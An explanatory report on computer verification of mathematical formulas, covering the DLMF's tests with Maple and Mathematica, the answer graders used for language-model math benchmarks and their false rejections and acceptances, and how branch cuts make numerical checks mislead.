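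After translating a case, the program used the computer algebra system to try to simplify the difference between the two sides to zero. It supplied the formula's conditions and a few general assumptions, such as that x is real and n is a natural number. The group found that adding further general assumptions reduced the number of successes.

If simplification failed, the program tried numbers. A variable with no special restrictions could take ten values:

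- the real numbers −2, −3/2, −½, ½, 3/2 and 2
- four complex numbers at distance 1 from zero, one in each quadrant: e^(iπ/6), e^(2iπ/3), e^(−5iπ/6) and e^(−iπ/3).

The group chose these values to cover different parts of the complex plane while avoiding 0, ±1 and ±i, where special functions are often undefined. Some variables had fewer options. For example, n could be 1, 2 or 3, and x could be ½, 3/2 or 2.

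The program tested every combination that met the conditions, up to 300. Equation 11.5.2 has two variables, which gives 100 combinations, and 25 of them met its conditions. The program stopped any calculation that took longer than 30 seconds. An equation passed only if its two sides differed by less than 0.001 at every point tested.

These choices affect what a pass means. Three unrestricted variables with ten values each have 1,000 combinations. If the program changes the last variable fastest, the first 300 combinations include only three values of the first variable. Because x is always positive, an equation that fails only for negative x can pass, as x − |x| = 0 did in Maxima. The tolerance is absolute, so any two numbers smaller than 0.0005 in size count as equal.

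Mathematica could not confirm Equation 18.5.8, which writes a Jacobi polynomial as a sum, by simplification, but the equation passed a numerical test with 81 combinations of values. When n = 3, both sides are cubic polynomials in x. Two different cubics can agree at three values of x, so the test doesn't prove the equation even for that n.

### Results of the two tests

| | Maple, 2018 | Maple, 2022 | Mathematica, 2022 |
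|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 4,078 | 6,623 | 6,623 |
| Translated | 2,405 | 4,114 | 4,713 |
| Confirmed by simplification | 660 | 1,084 | 1,235 |
| Passed numerically | 418 | 698 | 784 |
| Share of translated cases that passed either check | 45% | 43% | 43% |

LaCASt's coverage improved between the tests. The old version could translate 31% of the 2022 cases, while the new one translated 62% into Maple and 71% into Mathematica. The share of translated cases that passed hardly changed, although the second test included integrals and sums that the first had left out.

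A later report on the project, *Methods and Tools to Advance the Retrieval of Mathematical Knowledge* (2023), puts the share for Mathematica at 48%. It also describes a harder task, translating general LaTeX without the DLMF's special commands. LaCASt translated 27% of those formulas correctly, compared with 9% for Mathematica's own import function. Language models usually write general LaTeX, so a checker for their answers can't rely on the DLMF's commands.

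Mathematica ran numerical tests on 3,474 of the cases that it had not confirmed by simplification. Of these, 784 passed, 1,784 failed, 655 ran out of time and 180 ended in a Mathematica error. The published totals don't include outcomes for the other 71.

About 690 of the 1,784 failures occurred at only some of the tested points, and the rest occurred at every point. (The paper gives 691 in its text and 687 in a table.) Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute most failures to missing conditions and to branch cuts, the curves across which a function's computed value jumps. The group's 2019 paper gives equation 12.7.10 as an example. Its two sides agree to about nine decimal places at 1 + i and 1 − i but differ by about 2.5 at −1 + i and −1 − i.

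Results also varied by subject. In the chapter on elementary functions, such as sines and logarithms, 414 of 564 translated cases (73%) passed one of the two checks. In the chapter on elliptic integrals, only 69 of 416 (17%) passed, and 215 failed at every tested point. One possible reason is a difference in conventions. Cohl and colleagues had warned that some systems describe an elliptic integral by a number k and others by its square. A translator that didn't account for this would produce wrong values almost everywhere. The 2022 paper doesn't report how many failures had this cause.

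### Checking the numerical check

Greiner-Petter and colleagues checked the reliability of their numerical test by running it on the 1,235 cases that Mathematica had already confirmed by simplification. A reliable test should pass all of them, but this one rejected 94 (7.6%). Each of those 94 cases still passed at one or more test points.

In 74 of the 94 cases, Mathematica returned "Indeterminate" at some point, and in five it returned infinity. The program had probably chosen values where the formula is undefined. The remaining 15 cases covered 14 distinct equations, because one equation appears in two chapters. Twelve of the 14 failed because the DLMF gave a condition only in the surrounding text, where the program could not find it. The other two failed because of a bug in Mathematica.

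The group concluded that the numerical test is reliable, at least for fairly simple formulas. But the experiment measured only false rejections. To measure false acceptances, they would have needed to test formulas they knew were wrong. The two checks also used the same translation, so a mistake in the translation could make both pass.

This happened with equation 1.4.8, which equates the second derivative of f with the derivative of its first derivative. The DLMF writes f instead of f(x), so LaCASt treated f as an ordinary variable that doesn't depend on x. Its derivative is then zero, and Mathematica reduced the equation to 0 = 0. The equation also passed the numerical test. It is true, but passing these checks is no evidence of that, because the false claim that the second derivative of every function is five times its first derivative would also have become 0 = 0.

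This kind of mistake occurred mostly in the first three chapters, where many formulas apply to functions in general. The group had tried to exclude such cases by removing formulas without special commands, but the DLMF has a special command for derivatives too.

Even when the translation is correct, a pass can cover less than the original formula. In 65 of the 1,235 cases, Mathematica reduced the difference to zero only under a condition, and the group counted these as successes. In 20 of them, the condition was the DLMF's own in a different form, and in 15 it appeared in the surrounding text. The other 30 conditions came from branch cuts, and Mathematica confirmed those formulas only where the conditions hold.

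### Bugs in Maple and Mathematica

The tests revealed a serious error in Maple's simplify command. Equation 7.18.4 concerns the nth derivative of e^(z²) erfc(z), where erfc is the complementary error function. Maple 2016 simplified this derivative to 0 for general n. That can't be right, because when n = 0 the expression is the original function, which equals 1 at z = 0. Maplesoft, the company that makes Maple, confirmed the bug.

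The false zero would keep Maple from confirming the correct formula, since the other side isn't zero. It would also make a symbolic check pass the false claim that the derivative is always 0.

Later versions of Maple behave differently but still have trouble with this formula. Maple 2020 turns the derivative into a complicated double sum. The sum is close to the correct value when z is small, but the error grows with z, perhaps because of rounding.

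Mathematica had several problems with integrals. In equation 10.9.1, an integral equals the Bessel function J₀(z). By default, Mathematica returns J₀(|z|) with the condition that z is real. This is correct, because J₀ has the same value at z and −z. But the group's program used a command that removes the condition without changing the result. It then tested complex values of z, where J₀(|z|) usually differs from J₀(z), so the correct equation failed. At e^(iπ/6), for example, J₀(z) is about 0.868 − 0.203i, while J₀(|z|) is about 0.765.

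The group could avoid this by telling Mathematica not to generate conditions, but that caused errors elsewhere. In equation 8.4.4, the integral of e⁻ᵗ/t from z to infinity equals Γ(0, z), a form of the incomplete gamma function. With conditions turned off, Mathematica returned Γ(0, z) + ln z. A numerical check at z = 1 would miss this error because ln 1 = 0, but at z = 2 the result is wrong by about 0.69.

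Sometimes the answer depended on whether the program entered a number as a fraction or a decimal. For equation 10.43.8, the difference between the two sides should be zero. When both variables were 1.5, Mathematica returned 0.398942, and when they were 3/2 it returned "Indeterminate". Wolfram's developers traced this to a term that becomes infinity divided by infinity at that value. Taking a limit instead of substituting the number gave the correct result, 0.

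For another integral, the program gave the correct answer with the fraction 3/2 but crashed with the decimal 1.5. The developers said the crash had existed since a version released in 2016, and they fixed it in 2020.

The second test found no new error in the DLMF as serious as the wrong sign. Most of the new problems were in the information attached to formulas. For example, the DLMF's markup had mislabeled two sets of polynomials as Legendre functions since 2010. The formulas looked correct on the page but linked to the wrong definitions.

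### The group's own verdict

Greiner-Petter and colleagues' terms for wrong verdicts can be confusing. They were looking for errors, so they treated a failed check as a positive result. They called a correct formula that fails (a false rejection, for someone marking answers) a "false positive", and a wrong formula that passes (a false acceptance) a "true negative". But they also called equation 1.4.8 a "false positive", although it passed.

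They concluded that the method is useful for maintaining the DLMF and for finding bugs in Maple and Mathematica. A person still has to investigate each failure, and a large share of the failures involve correct formulas. They also wrote that testing a few values can never give enough confidence to verify a formula, and that trustworthy verification "might be out of reach".

They suggested choosing test values to suit the functions in each formula, including values near branch cuts, and using numerical methods that place strict bounds on the result. Mei and Douglas (*Beyond LLM Judge*, 2026) later translated about 1,000 DLMF entries into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and used numerical tests as only one of several checks.

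## How are models' answers graded, and how often are correct ones rejected?

A program that grades a language model usually compares one short final answer with a reference answer. The algebra is simpler than in most of the DLMF's formulas, but the program first has to find the answer in a page of text and translate it from ordinary LaTeX. Errors in these steps cause it to reject many correct answers. Xin rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms and gave them to four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Math-Verify, a widely used grading library from the AI company Hugging Face, rejected answers mainly because of spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop after a fraction.

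### One answer, from text to verdict

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026) describes the grader for its benchmark of 35,368 symbolic mathematics problems. The reference answer to one problem is ½√x. Suppose a model writes a page of working and ends with "The final answer is:", followed by the LaTeX formula `$$y = \frac{\sqrt{x}}{2}$$`.

The grader first extracts the formula from the response. The benchmark's instructions ask for this kind of last line, and the grader searches for it with a regular expression, a pattern that matches text. If it finds no match, it tries other patterns, such as one for the last boxed formula. The grader finds a formula in 98% of responses. According to Shalyt and colleagues, most of the rest contain no usable answer, for example because the model declared the problem impossible.

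Extraction can also lose good answers. *INTEGRALBENCH* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a formula and its decimal value in JSON, a plain-text format for data. One model gave π⁴/16 and 6.0880681896, which agree, but it put the JSON inside a LaTeX box. The grader couldn't read the result, so it rejected the answer without comparing the mathematics.

The next step is normalisation, which removes differences that don't affect the meaning. ASyMOB's grader deletes commands such as `\displaystyle`, which only changes the size of the type. It also has to remove the "y =", because the reference answer is just ½√x.

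SymPy's LaTeX parser then turns the cleaned text into an expression tree. It fails on about 9% of answers, and for those the grader uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to translate the LaTeX into SymPy code. Gemini is given only the final formula and doesn't judge whether it is correct. Shalyt and colleagues argue that translating a formula is much easier than solving the problem, so a model can translate answers it couldn't have found itself.

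The quickest way to compare the two answers is as text, and some graders start with that. It wouldn't help here, because the reference might be written as a different string, `\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}`. Mathematica's answer to the same problem, e^(½(log x − 2 log 2)), looks even less familiar, but all three versions equal 0.707107 at x = 2.

ASyMOB's grader compares an answer with the reference answer both symbolically and numerically, and accepts it if either comparison succeeds. The numerical comparison substitutes random values five times and requires the results to agree to within 0.002% each time. For indefinite integrals, both comparisons allow the two answers to differ by a constant. For example, sin²x and −cos²x are both antiderivatives of sin 2x, and their difference is 1 for every x.

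Accepting an answer that passes either the symbolic or the numerical check makes sense if the main worry is rejecting correct answers. SymPy does not recognise two of the five harder expressions for the number 1 that ASyMOB inserts into problems, and a numerical comparison can catch correct answers that SymPy misses. But it also gives a wrong answer two chances to pass. Shalyt and colleagues consider false acceptances highly unlikely, but they don't report testing the checks on answers they knew to be wrong.

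Graders also need a time limit. Xin allowed five seconds for each comparison, which matches Math-Verify's documented limit for symbolic comparisons. Most graders count an unfinished comparison as a wrong answer.

ASyMOB instead left out answers that SymPy could not test, which made up 2.4% of those that had reached the comparison stage. Some of the benchmark's answers are hard to evaluate, such as e^(838310/4), a number with about 91,000 digits. Leaving out untestable answers avoids marking correct ones wrong, but the score then covers only the answers that SymPy could handle. If models do worse on problems with unwieldy answers, the score will be too high.

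A grader can also reject a correct answer because the reference answer is wrong, which better parsing or algebra cannot fix. Shalyt and colleagues cite research that found mislabeled answers or formatting errors in up to 5–10% of the problems in existing mathematics benchmarks.

### An audit of four checkers

Researchers often measure false rejections by collecting models' answers and having people decide which are correct. Xin avoided the human judgment by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value. If the reference is ½, then 0.5, 2/4, and ½ followed by a space are also correct. A checker that rejects any of these has made an error, whatever the original question was.

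The audit used 4,990 answers. About 3,000 came from three collections of mathematics problems. Xin created the other 2,000 in the usual formats because some kinds of answer were rare. For example, sets and intervals accounted for only 0.1% of the collected answers. Xin applied 43 rewrites, including some designed to make the answer wrong, and obtained 307,420 verdicts.

Two of the four checkers were configurations of Math-Verify. The default looks for LaTeX, and the other looks for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third checker, from the DeepSeek-Math project, cleans both answers and compares them as strings, without doing any algebra. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then a symbolic comparison with SymPy.

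Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is said to support. This is fair, but it means the checkers weren't all tested on the same pairs. The last column of the table estimates, from Xin's counts, how each would have scored on all 31,266 equivalent pairs.

| Checker | Pairs scored | Accepted | Returned a verdict | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | About 87% |
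| SymPy cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | About 42% |

On the full set, the text comparison loses its lead because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4 for ½. Neither is within its stated scope. The ranking also changes when Xin leaves out the 2,000 made-up answers. The SymPy cascade then accepts 88.3% and the text comparison 87.8%. The differences between the Math-Verify configurations are more robust. Although the configurations belong to the same library, they gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs.

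A benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on a setting that few papers report. Xin recommends that researchers state the name, version and configuration of the checker they used.

#### Full stops and line breaks

Both configurations of Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` as a match for itself but rejected it when a full stop or a line break followed. Spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default configuration's rejections and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's. A Hugging Face guide had reported that about 6% of reference answers failed to match themselves in a standard grading program, and blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin's results suggest that much of the problem could be easier to fix than LaTeX parsing.

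These figures don't measure how many correct answers a model would lose in practice. About half of the 31,266 pairs tested spacing or punctuation, so errors on those pairs strongly affected the totals. The default configuration accepted about 97% of the other pairs. How often a full stop causes a rejection also depends on where the model puts it. If it comes after the closing brace of a box, a grader that extracts only the contents of the box will leave it out.

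When Xin put answers inside a LaTeX box, the default configuration accepted 75.1% of them, the plain-expression configuration 8.0%, and the text comparison none. Xin didn't count these rejections as errors, because another program may reasonably be expected to remove the box first. But a developer who assumes that the checker removes it could have many correct answers rejected.

Other answer formats had similar effects. Only the default configuration accepted answers in scientific notation or with a percent sign, and it accepted all of them. All three configurations rejected more than half of the answers that began with "The answer is".

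The audit's figures don't establish a lower bound on the false rejection rate for real model outputs, although Xin describes them as one. Real outputs contain a different mixture of formats. One audited checker also rejected 46% of the correct answers it was supposed to support, which is higher than the rate of about 38% that another study mentioned by Xin measured on real outputs. The audit is better evidence about which formats cause errors than about how often errors occur.

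#### Wrong verdicts and missing ones

The text comparison always returned a verdict, and its errors were all rejections of correct answers. The SymPy cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the pairs and accepted the rest. About two-thirds of its failures were sets or unreduced fractions, none of which it could process.

This is why Xin reports coverage separately from accuracy. The cascade made no mistakes on the equivalent answers it could read, so a better parser would help more than better simplification. (Its numerical tolerance did let it accept some wrong whole numbers.) A single acceptance rate of 87.3% might wrongly suggest that its algebra is unreliable. The distinction between parsing and algebra failures doesn't affect the graded model's score if the grader counts both as wrong.

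Combining checkers can help because they fail on different formats. The default version of Math-Verify often fails on punctuation but handles unreduced fractions, while the text comparison often fails on unreduced fractions but handles punctuation. Xin's figures imply that a grader that accepted any answer passed by either of these two would have accepted about 99% of the equivalent pairs. Most of the remaining failures would have involved sets.

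Neither checker accepted any of the answers that Xin had made wrong by 1, so the combination would have rejected them all too. This is encouraging, but other kinds of wrong answer might get past one of the checkers. Because the combination accepts any answer that either checker accepts, it can accept more correct answers than one checker alone, but also more wrong ones.

### Answers that need more than a formula

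A general-purpose checker often can't handle the answers to research problems. Developers can write better checks for these answers, but they also change the questions to make the answers easier to grade.

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) collects answers to 71 physics research problems in two steps. The model first solves a problem in ordinary text and mathematics. It then writes its final answer as code in a Python template supplied with the question, so the grader doesn't have to interpret LaTeX. A correct solution can still fail if the model makes a mistake in the code.

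The benchmark has three main kinds of answer:

- For a number, the physicist who wrote the problem sets the tolerance. An exact number has to match to 12 significant digits by default, which leaves some room for rounding.
- For a formula, the grader tries SymPy's equality tests and simplification. If these aren't enough, it uses routines written for that particular expression.
- If a formula would be too complicated or could take too many forms, the question asks for a Python function instead. The grader runs the function on inputs chosen by a physicist, including extreme cases.

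An answer with several parts passes only if every part is correct. The grader stops after 30 seconds unless the author of the problem has allowed more time.

Asking the model for a function avoids having to prove two formulas equal. The function can use a different method from the expert's, as long as it returns the right values. As with any numerical check, though, a pass covers only the inputs tested.

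The benchmark's published example shows why those inputs matter. The problem is to find how accurately a quantum computer can prepare a certain state when each two-qubit operation has an error probability of p. The answer is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are polynomials in p. Its value is about 0.991 at p = 0.1, but 1 − 0.00000064 at p = 0.001. A grader that tested only p = 0.001, with a tolerance of one in a million, would accept the answer 1, which a symbolic check would reject.

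Zhu and colleagues also tried to make answers hard to guess. Numbers such as 0, ½ and π turn up so often in physics that a model can get them right after faulty reasoning. A better way of comparing answers would not catch these lucky guesses, so they asked for quantities with less predictable values. When they needed a yes-or-no question, they asked several related ones and required all the answers to be correct.

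#### When the order of a product matters

Some answers in quantum physics contain operators, for which AB and BA can be different. Ordinary algebra treats the two products as equal, and substituting numbers can't reveal the difference, because numbers can be multiplied in any order.

Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025) needed to grade such answers for *CMT-BENCHMARK*, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the physics of large collections of interacting particles. In one example, the operator c removes an electron from a particular state and c† adds one. The product c†c is 1 if the state is occupied and 0 if it is empty, and cc† is the reverse, so cc† + c†c = 1.

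Suppose the reference answer is 1 − c†c and the model writes cc†, which is equivalent. A checker that treated the operators as ordinary variables would compare 1 − xy with xy and reject the model's correct answer. It would also wrongly accept c†c when the answer was cc†, even though one expression is 1 exactly when the other is 0.

The benchmark's grader uses non-commuting SymPy symbols, whose order matters. It then applies rules like the one above to put both answers in "normal order", with every c† to the left of every c. In this form, cc† becomes 1 − c†c, which matches the reference. This method extends canonical forms from polynomials to operators.

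The parser needed help, so the problem writers listed all the variables that should appear in an answer and told the grader, but not the model, which of them were operators. One question also forbids the summation sign and the common abbreviation "H.c.", which stands for a second term that physicists usually don't write out. A physicist would understand either, but the grader might fail to parse them.

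Problem authors could run their own reference answers through the parser before submitting a problem. This is a simple form of Xin's test, and it catches unreadable answers before any model loses a point over them. The parser still failed on a few problems, which people graded by hand. Hand grading is practical for 50 problems but not for the hundreds of thousands of answers a training run can produce.

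### A formula compared with the wrong number

Tang and colleagues built IntegralBench from a handbook and integration competitions. It consists of 317 definite integrals, and for each one a model has to give an exact formula and a decimal approximation. In one example, the formula is −(π/16)Li₂(−4), where Li₂ is the dilogarithm, a special function, and the decimal value is 0.465336591.

The program grades the decimal by checking that it is within 0.000001 of the reference. To grade the formula, a DeepSeek model writes Python code that evaluates it. According to the paper's description, the program then compares the result with the tested model's own decimal answer, not with the reference.

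Such a test would show only that the model's two answers agree with each other. If the model dropped the minus sign and wrote (π/16)Li₂(−4), with the decimal value −0.465336591, its formula would pass. The formula 0 with the decimal 0 would pass for every integral in the benchmark. The test would also reject a correct formula if the model miscalculated the decimal.

But the paper's results don't fit this rule. Tang and colleagues write that the most common failure was a correct formula with a wrong decimal value. Their evidence is that every model scored higher on formulas than on decimals. Under the rule they describe, such an answer would fail both tests. Apart from borderline cases near the tolerance, a formula could pass while its decimal failed only if both were wrong in the same way.

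GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, made three attempts at each problem. The program accepted at least one of its formulas on 149 problems and at least one of its decimals on 85, so on at least 64 problems it accepted a formula but never a decimal. The meaning of this gap depends on what the program compared the formulas with. If it used the model's own decimals, practically all those acceptances were false, but if it used the reference values, the model had found correct formulas and then made arithmetic errors.

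The second explanation is much more plausible. Calculating a dilogarithm to six decimal places without software is difficult, so a model could easily find the right formula and get the number wrong. It seems less likely that a model would so often evaluate a wrong formula that accurately. The program therefore probably used the reference values, and the paper describes it incorrectly. A grader built from that description would still have the fault.

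Even with the right comparison, the test would pass a model that wrote the decimal 0.465336591 in place of the exact formula. The reference decimals also don't independently check the reference formulas, because a language model was instructed to produce them by evaluating the handbook's formula and not to integrate numerically. If the handbook contained a misprint, the reference formula and decimal would agree but both be wrong. People inspected the answers, but numerical integration could have caught such an error automatically.

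### Should a language model decide instead?

Many of the rejections in Xin's audit would look obviously wrong to a person, such as marking ½ incorrect because of a full stop. A language model can also ignore the full stop, read an answer that begins with "The answer is", and recognise that −4in and −4ni are the same product, all without separate parsers for sets, units or operators. This is the main argument for using a second model as a judge, and it is strongest when answers are easy to compare but come in many formats.

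The argument against using a language model as a judge is that it makes different kinds of errors. Zhu and colleagues avoided judges because their verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt or the format of the answer, especially when the material is too difficult for the judge. Shalyt and colleagues also worried that a judge may respond to familiar patterns instead of doing the mathematics. A SymPy comparison can fail too, but the same version of SymPy gives the same result each time if the random values are fixed, and a developer can trace the failure to a particular step.

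The two approaches also tend to err in opposite directions. *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a comparison cited by Xin, found that rule-based checkers mostly fail because their parsing is brittle, whereas model judges are vulnerable to answers that exploit their weaknesses. The first problem causes correct answers to be rejected, and the second causes wrong ones to be accepted. Which error is worse depends partly on whether the grades will be used to train the model.

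A compromise is to use a judge only for answers that the checker rejects, as the two benchmarks described earlier do. How well this works depends on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and all wrong ones, and a judge then accepts 95% of the rejected correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones.

| | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
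| Correct answers out of 1,000 | 600 | 50 |
| Accepted by the checker alone | 540 | 45 |
| Correct answers restored by the judge | 57 | About 5 |
| Wrong answers accepted by the judge | 12 | About 28 |
| Final score | 60.9% | About 7.8% |

On the easier benchmark, the judge raises the score from 54% to 60.9%, close to the true figure of 60%. On the harder one, the checker's score of 4.5% was already close to the true 5%, and the judge makes it much less accurate. Only five answers there were wrongly rejected and could be restored, while the judge's 3% error rate applies to 950 wrong answers. A judge is therefore least useful where most answers are wrong, and those problems are also likely to be the hardest for the judge.

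ASyMOB's grader uses a language model only to translate formulas that SymPy's parser can't read. SymPy still checks whether the expressions are equal. This handles many formatting problems without relying on a model to judge the mathematics, but the model could still misread an ambiguous formula or correct a mistake in it without being asked to. The translation is a short piece of code, so a person can compare it with the original formula.

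Even this is unnecessary for simple formatting errors. A few lines of code can remove a full stop or a line break, and Kahlmeyer and colleagues' timings suggest that a numerical comparison adds only a few hundredths of a second. It makes sense to fix these errors first and keep the language model for answers that remain unreadable.

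## How do branch cuts make a check mislead?

Logarithms, square roots and inverse trigonometric functions have branch cuts, curves in the complex plane across which their computed values jump. A numerical check can pass a false identity between such functions if every test point lies on the side of a cut where the identity holds. Branch cuts can also make a check reject a correct formula, because different systems put the cuts in different places.

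### Why the complex logarithm jumps

Any complex number except 0 can be written as re^(iθ), where r is its distance from 0 and θ is its angle, measured anticlockwise from the positive real axis. One logarithm of it is ln r + iθ. Adding a full turn of 2π to the angle gives the same number, so each of these numbers has infinitely many logarithms, spaced 2πi apart. The logarithms of −1, for example, include −πi, πi and 3πi.

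A nonzero complex number has infinitely many logarithms, and a program has to return one of them. Most return the principal value, whose imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π, so log(−1) is πi. The principal value jumps across the negative real axis. The logarithm of −1 + 0.001i is about 3.1406i and that of −1 − 0.001i is about −3.1406i, although the two numbers are only 0.002 apart.

The position of the cut is a convention. In *Reasoning about the elementary functions of complex analysis* (2000), Corless, Jeffrey and colleagues mention that one of them learned to use angles from 0 up to 2π, which moves the cut to the positive real axis. They compare the cut to the boundary between one day and the next, which astronomers put at noon until 1925.

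The square root has the same branch cut as the logarithm because √z is usually defined as e^(½ log z). Its value is close to i just above −1 in the complex plane and close to −i just below.

### The unwinding number

The rule log(zw) = log z + log w adds two angles, and the sum can fall outside the range of the principal value. If z and w are both −1, the right side is πi + πi = 2πi, but the left side is log 1 = 0, because 2πi is a logarithm of 1 but not the principal one.

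Corless and Jeffrey (1996), in *The Unwinding Number*, defined a function that counts the surplus turns. In the form that later papers use, it is

K(z) = (z − log eᶻ)/(2πi).

K(z) is always a whole number and depends only on the imaginary part of z. It is 0 when the imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π, 1 for the next 2π above that, and −1 for the next 2π below. The corrected rule is

log(zw) = log z + log w − 2πi K(log z + log w).

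For z = w = −1, K(2πi) is 1, so the right side is 2πi − 2πi = 0, as it should be.

The 1996 paper gave K the opposite sign. Some later papers explain that the inventors reversed it to reduce the number of minus signs in formulas. The Wolfram Function Repository's *UnwindingNumber* (2021) follows the later convention and warns users about the difference. Using that function in the 1996 version of the rule would give 4πi for log 1, twice the error of the uncorrected rule.

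Corless and Jeffrey came to the subject through a bug in an early version of the computer algebra system Derive, which simplified sin(arcsin z) to −z when z was greater than 1. The correct answer is always z. Derive rewrote the arcsine as an arctangent and then used a rule containing 1/√(1 + w²). Replacing this with √(1/(1 + w²)) fixed the bug. The two expressions differ only when 1 + w² is a negative real number, such as −1/3, its value when z = 2.

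Suppose a checker tests the uncorrected rule log(zw) = log z + log w at random complex numbers whose angles are independent and equally likely to take any value. The rule fails when the two angles add up to more than π or to −π or less. Each case has probability 1/8, so the rule fails for a quarter of pairs. Ten random pairs would all pass about 5.6% of the time, and 30 pairs about once in 5,600 attempts.

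But if the checker draws only positive real numbers, all the angles are zero and the rule passes however many pairs it tries. The same happens with complex numbers whose real parts are positive. Their angles are less than a quarter turn in either direction, so two of them can't add up to a half turn.

Several other familiar rules also do not always hold, including log(z²) = 2 log z, (zw)ᵃ = zᵃwᵃ and (zᵃ)ᵇ = zᵃᵇ. The rule e^(log z) = z still holds for every z except 0.

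### Two square-root identities that look alike

Phisanbut, Bradford and Davenport (2010), in *Geometry of Branch Cuts*, compare these two equations:

√(1 − z)√(1 + z) = √(1 − z²)

√(z − 1)√(z + 1) = √(z² − 1)

Squaring both sides of either equation shows only that the sides are equal or differ in sign, and the sign depends on the branch cuts. Both equations look obvious after squaring, but the one with 1 − z is true for every complex number, while the one with z − 1 fails on almost half of the plane.

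The rule √a√b = √(ab) holds when the sum of the angles of a and b is in the principal range. If z lies above the real axis, 1 + z does too, and 1 − z lies below it. One angle is then between 0 and π and the other between −π and 0, so their sum stays in range. If z lies below the axis, the same argument works with the signs reversed. If z is real, 1 − z and 1 + z can't both be negative, so the angles add up to at most π.

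The equation √(z − 1)√(z + 1) = √(z² − 1) can fail because z − 1 and z + 1 lie on the same side of the real axis, so their angles have the same sign and can add up to an angle outside the principal range, (−π, π]. At z = −2, the left side is i√3 × i = −√3, while the right side is √3. The equation fails wherever the real part of z is negative, except on the real segment from −1 to 0, and also on the negative half of the imaginary axis.

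The table shows how the choice of test points affects this equation and the rule for log(zw) when the checker calculates with complex numbers.

| Test points | Share that exposes log(zw) = log z + log w | Share that exposes √(z − 1)√(z + 1) = √(z² − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive real numbers | None | None |
| Complex numbers with positive real part | None | None |
| Real numbers from −1 to 1 | 25% | None |
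| Real numbers from −10 to 10 | 25% | 45% |
| Complex numbers in all directions | 25% | 50% |

A checker that accepts only real results does worse, because it discards z = −2, where √−3 isn't real, and tests the square-root equation only at values of at least 1, where the equation is true. The equation fails at four of the ten values that Greiner-Petter and colleagues used for the DLMF, so testing at those values would have caught the error.

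A symbolic check can go wrong on these equations too. Bradford and Davenport reported in *Towards Better Simplification of Elementary Functions* (2002) that Maple's simplify command did not reduce the difference between the two sides of the true equation to 0. Maple also has a "symbolic" option, which simplifies more but often returns something that isn't equal to the original expression. A developer who switched on this option to reduce false rejections would risk more false acceptances.

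#### A failure in a small region

Half of the plane is easy to hit with random complex points. But an identity can also fail in a much smaller region, as in an example that the numerical analyst William Kahan took from a problem in fluid flow:

2 arccosh(1 + 2z/3) − arccosh((5z + 12)/(3(z + 4))) = 2 arccosh(2(z + 3)√((z + 3)/(27(z + 4)))).

Here arccosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The equation is true except in a small teardrop-shaped region around part of the negative real axis, according to *Understanding Branch Cuts of Expressions* (England, Bradford and colleagues, 2013).

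The teardrop runs from −4.5 to −3 and is about 1.2 wide. The equation of its boundary gives an area of 3√3/4, or about 1.3. If a checker draws real and imaginary parts at random between −10 and 10, each point has about a 1 in 300 chance of landing inside. A hundred points would all miss it about 72% of the time. An engineer who replaced the left side with the shorter right side could therefore test the change quite thoroughly, see every test pass, and still get wrong results near z = −3.5.

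### A correct derivative and a wrong integral

The usual check of an antiderivative is to differentiate it. Consider

F(x) = (2/√3) arctan(tan(x/2)/√3).

The derivative of F is 1/(2 + cos x), so a checker that compares the two at random points will find that they agree. But using F to integrate 1/(2 + cos x) from 0 to 2π gives F(2π) − F(0) = 0 − 0 = 0. This is impossible because 1/(2 + cos x) is never less than 1/3, so the integral must be at least 2π/3. The correct value is 2π/√3, or about 3.63.

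The error arises at x = π, where tan(x/2) jumps from large positive values to large negative ones. The arctangent drops from π/2 to −π/2, so F drops by 2π/√3, which is exactly the missing amount. Differentiating F doesn't reveal the drop, because F has the right slope on both sides of it. A random test point would have to be exactly π to detect it.

*Errors in symbolic integration*, a page of advice for Maple users at the University of British Columbia, warns that definite integrals can come out wrong when a branch cut crosses the path of integration. It recommends comparing definite integrals with numerical approximations, or differentiating indefinite ones and comparing the result with the original function. For this integral, only the numerical comparison would find the mistake.

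The MaplePrimes post *Discontinuous Antiderivatives* contains a formula without the jump, which David W. Cantrell obtained from Derive:

G(x) = (x − 2 arctan(sin x/(2 + √3 + cos x)))/√3.

G also has the derivative 1/(2 + cos x), and G(2π) − G(0) is 2π/√3. This causes a problem for graders that allow two antiderivatives to differ by a constant, because F − G is 0 for x between −π and π but −2π/√3 for x between π and 3π. If the reference answer was G, a grader that tested values of x from 0 to 1 would accept F, while one that tested values from 0 to 10 would probably reject it. Rejecting F is harsh if the question asked only for an antiderivative, since many textbooks would give that answer, but accepting it is dangerous if the next step is to integrate from 0 to 2π.

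The same post gives Robert Israel's example of another antiderivative that jumps, for the integral of |eˣ + cos x| from −2 to 0. The antiderivative is eˣ + sin x multiplied by the sign of eˣ + cos x. It passes the derivative test everywhere except at about x = −1.746, where the sign changes and the antiderivative jumps. Subtracting its values at the end points gives about 0.226, but the integral is about 1.846.

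*On Kahan's Rules for Determining Branch Cuts* (Chyzak, Davenport and colleagues, 2011) describes a related mistake in early integration programs. For the integral of 2x/(x² − 1) from −2 to 2, these programs found the antiderivative ln(x² − 1), which is ln 3 at both ends, and returned 0. The integrand is infinite at −1 and 1, so the integral has no ordinary value.

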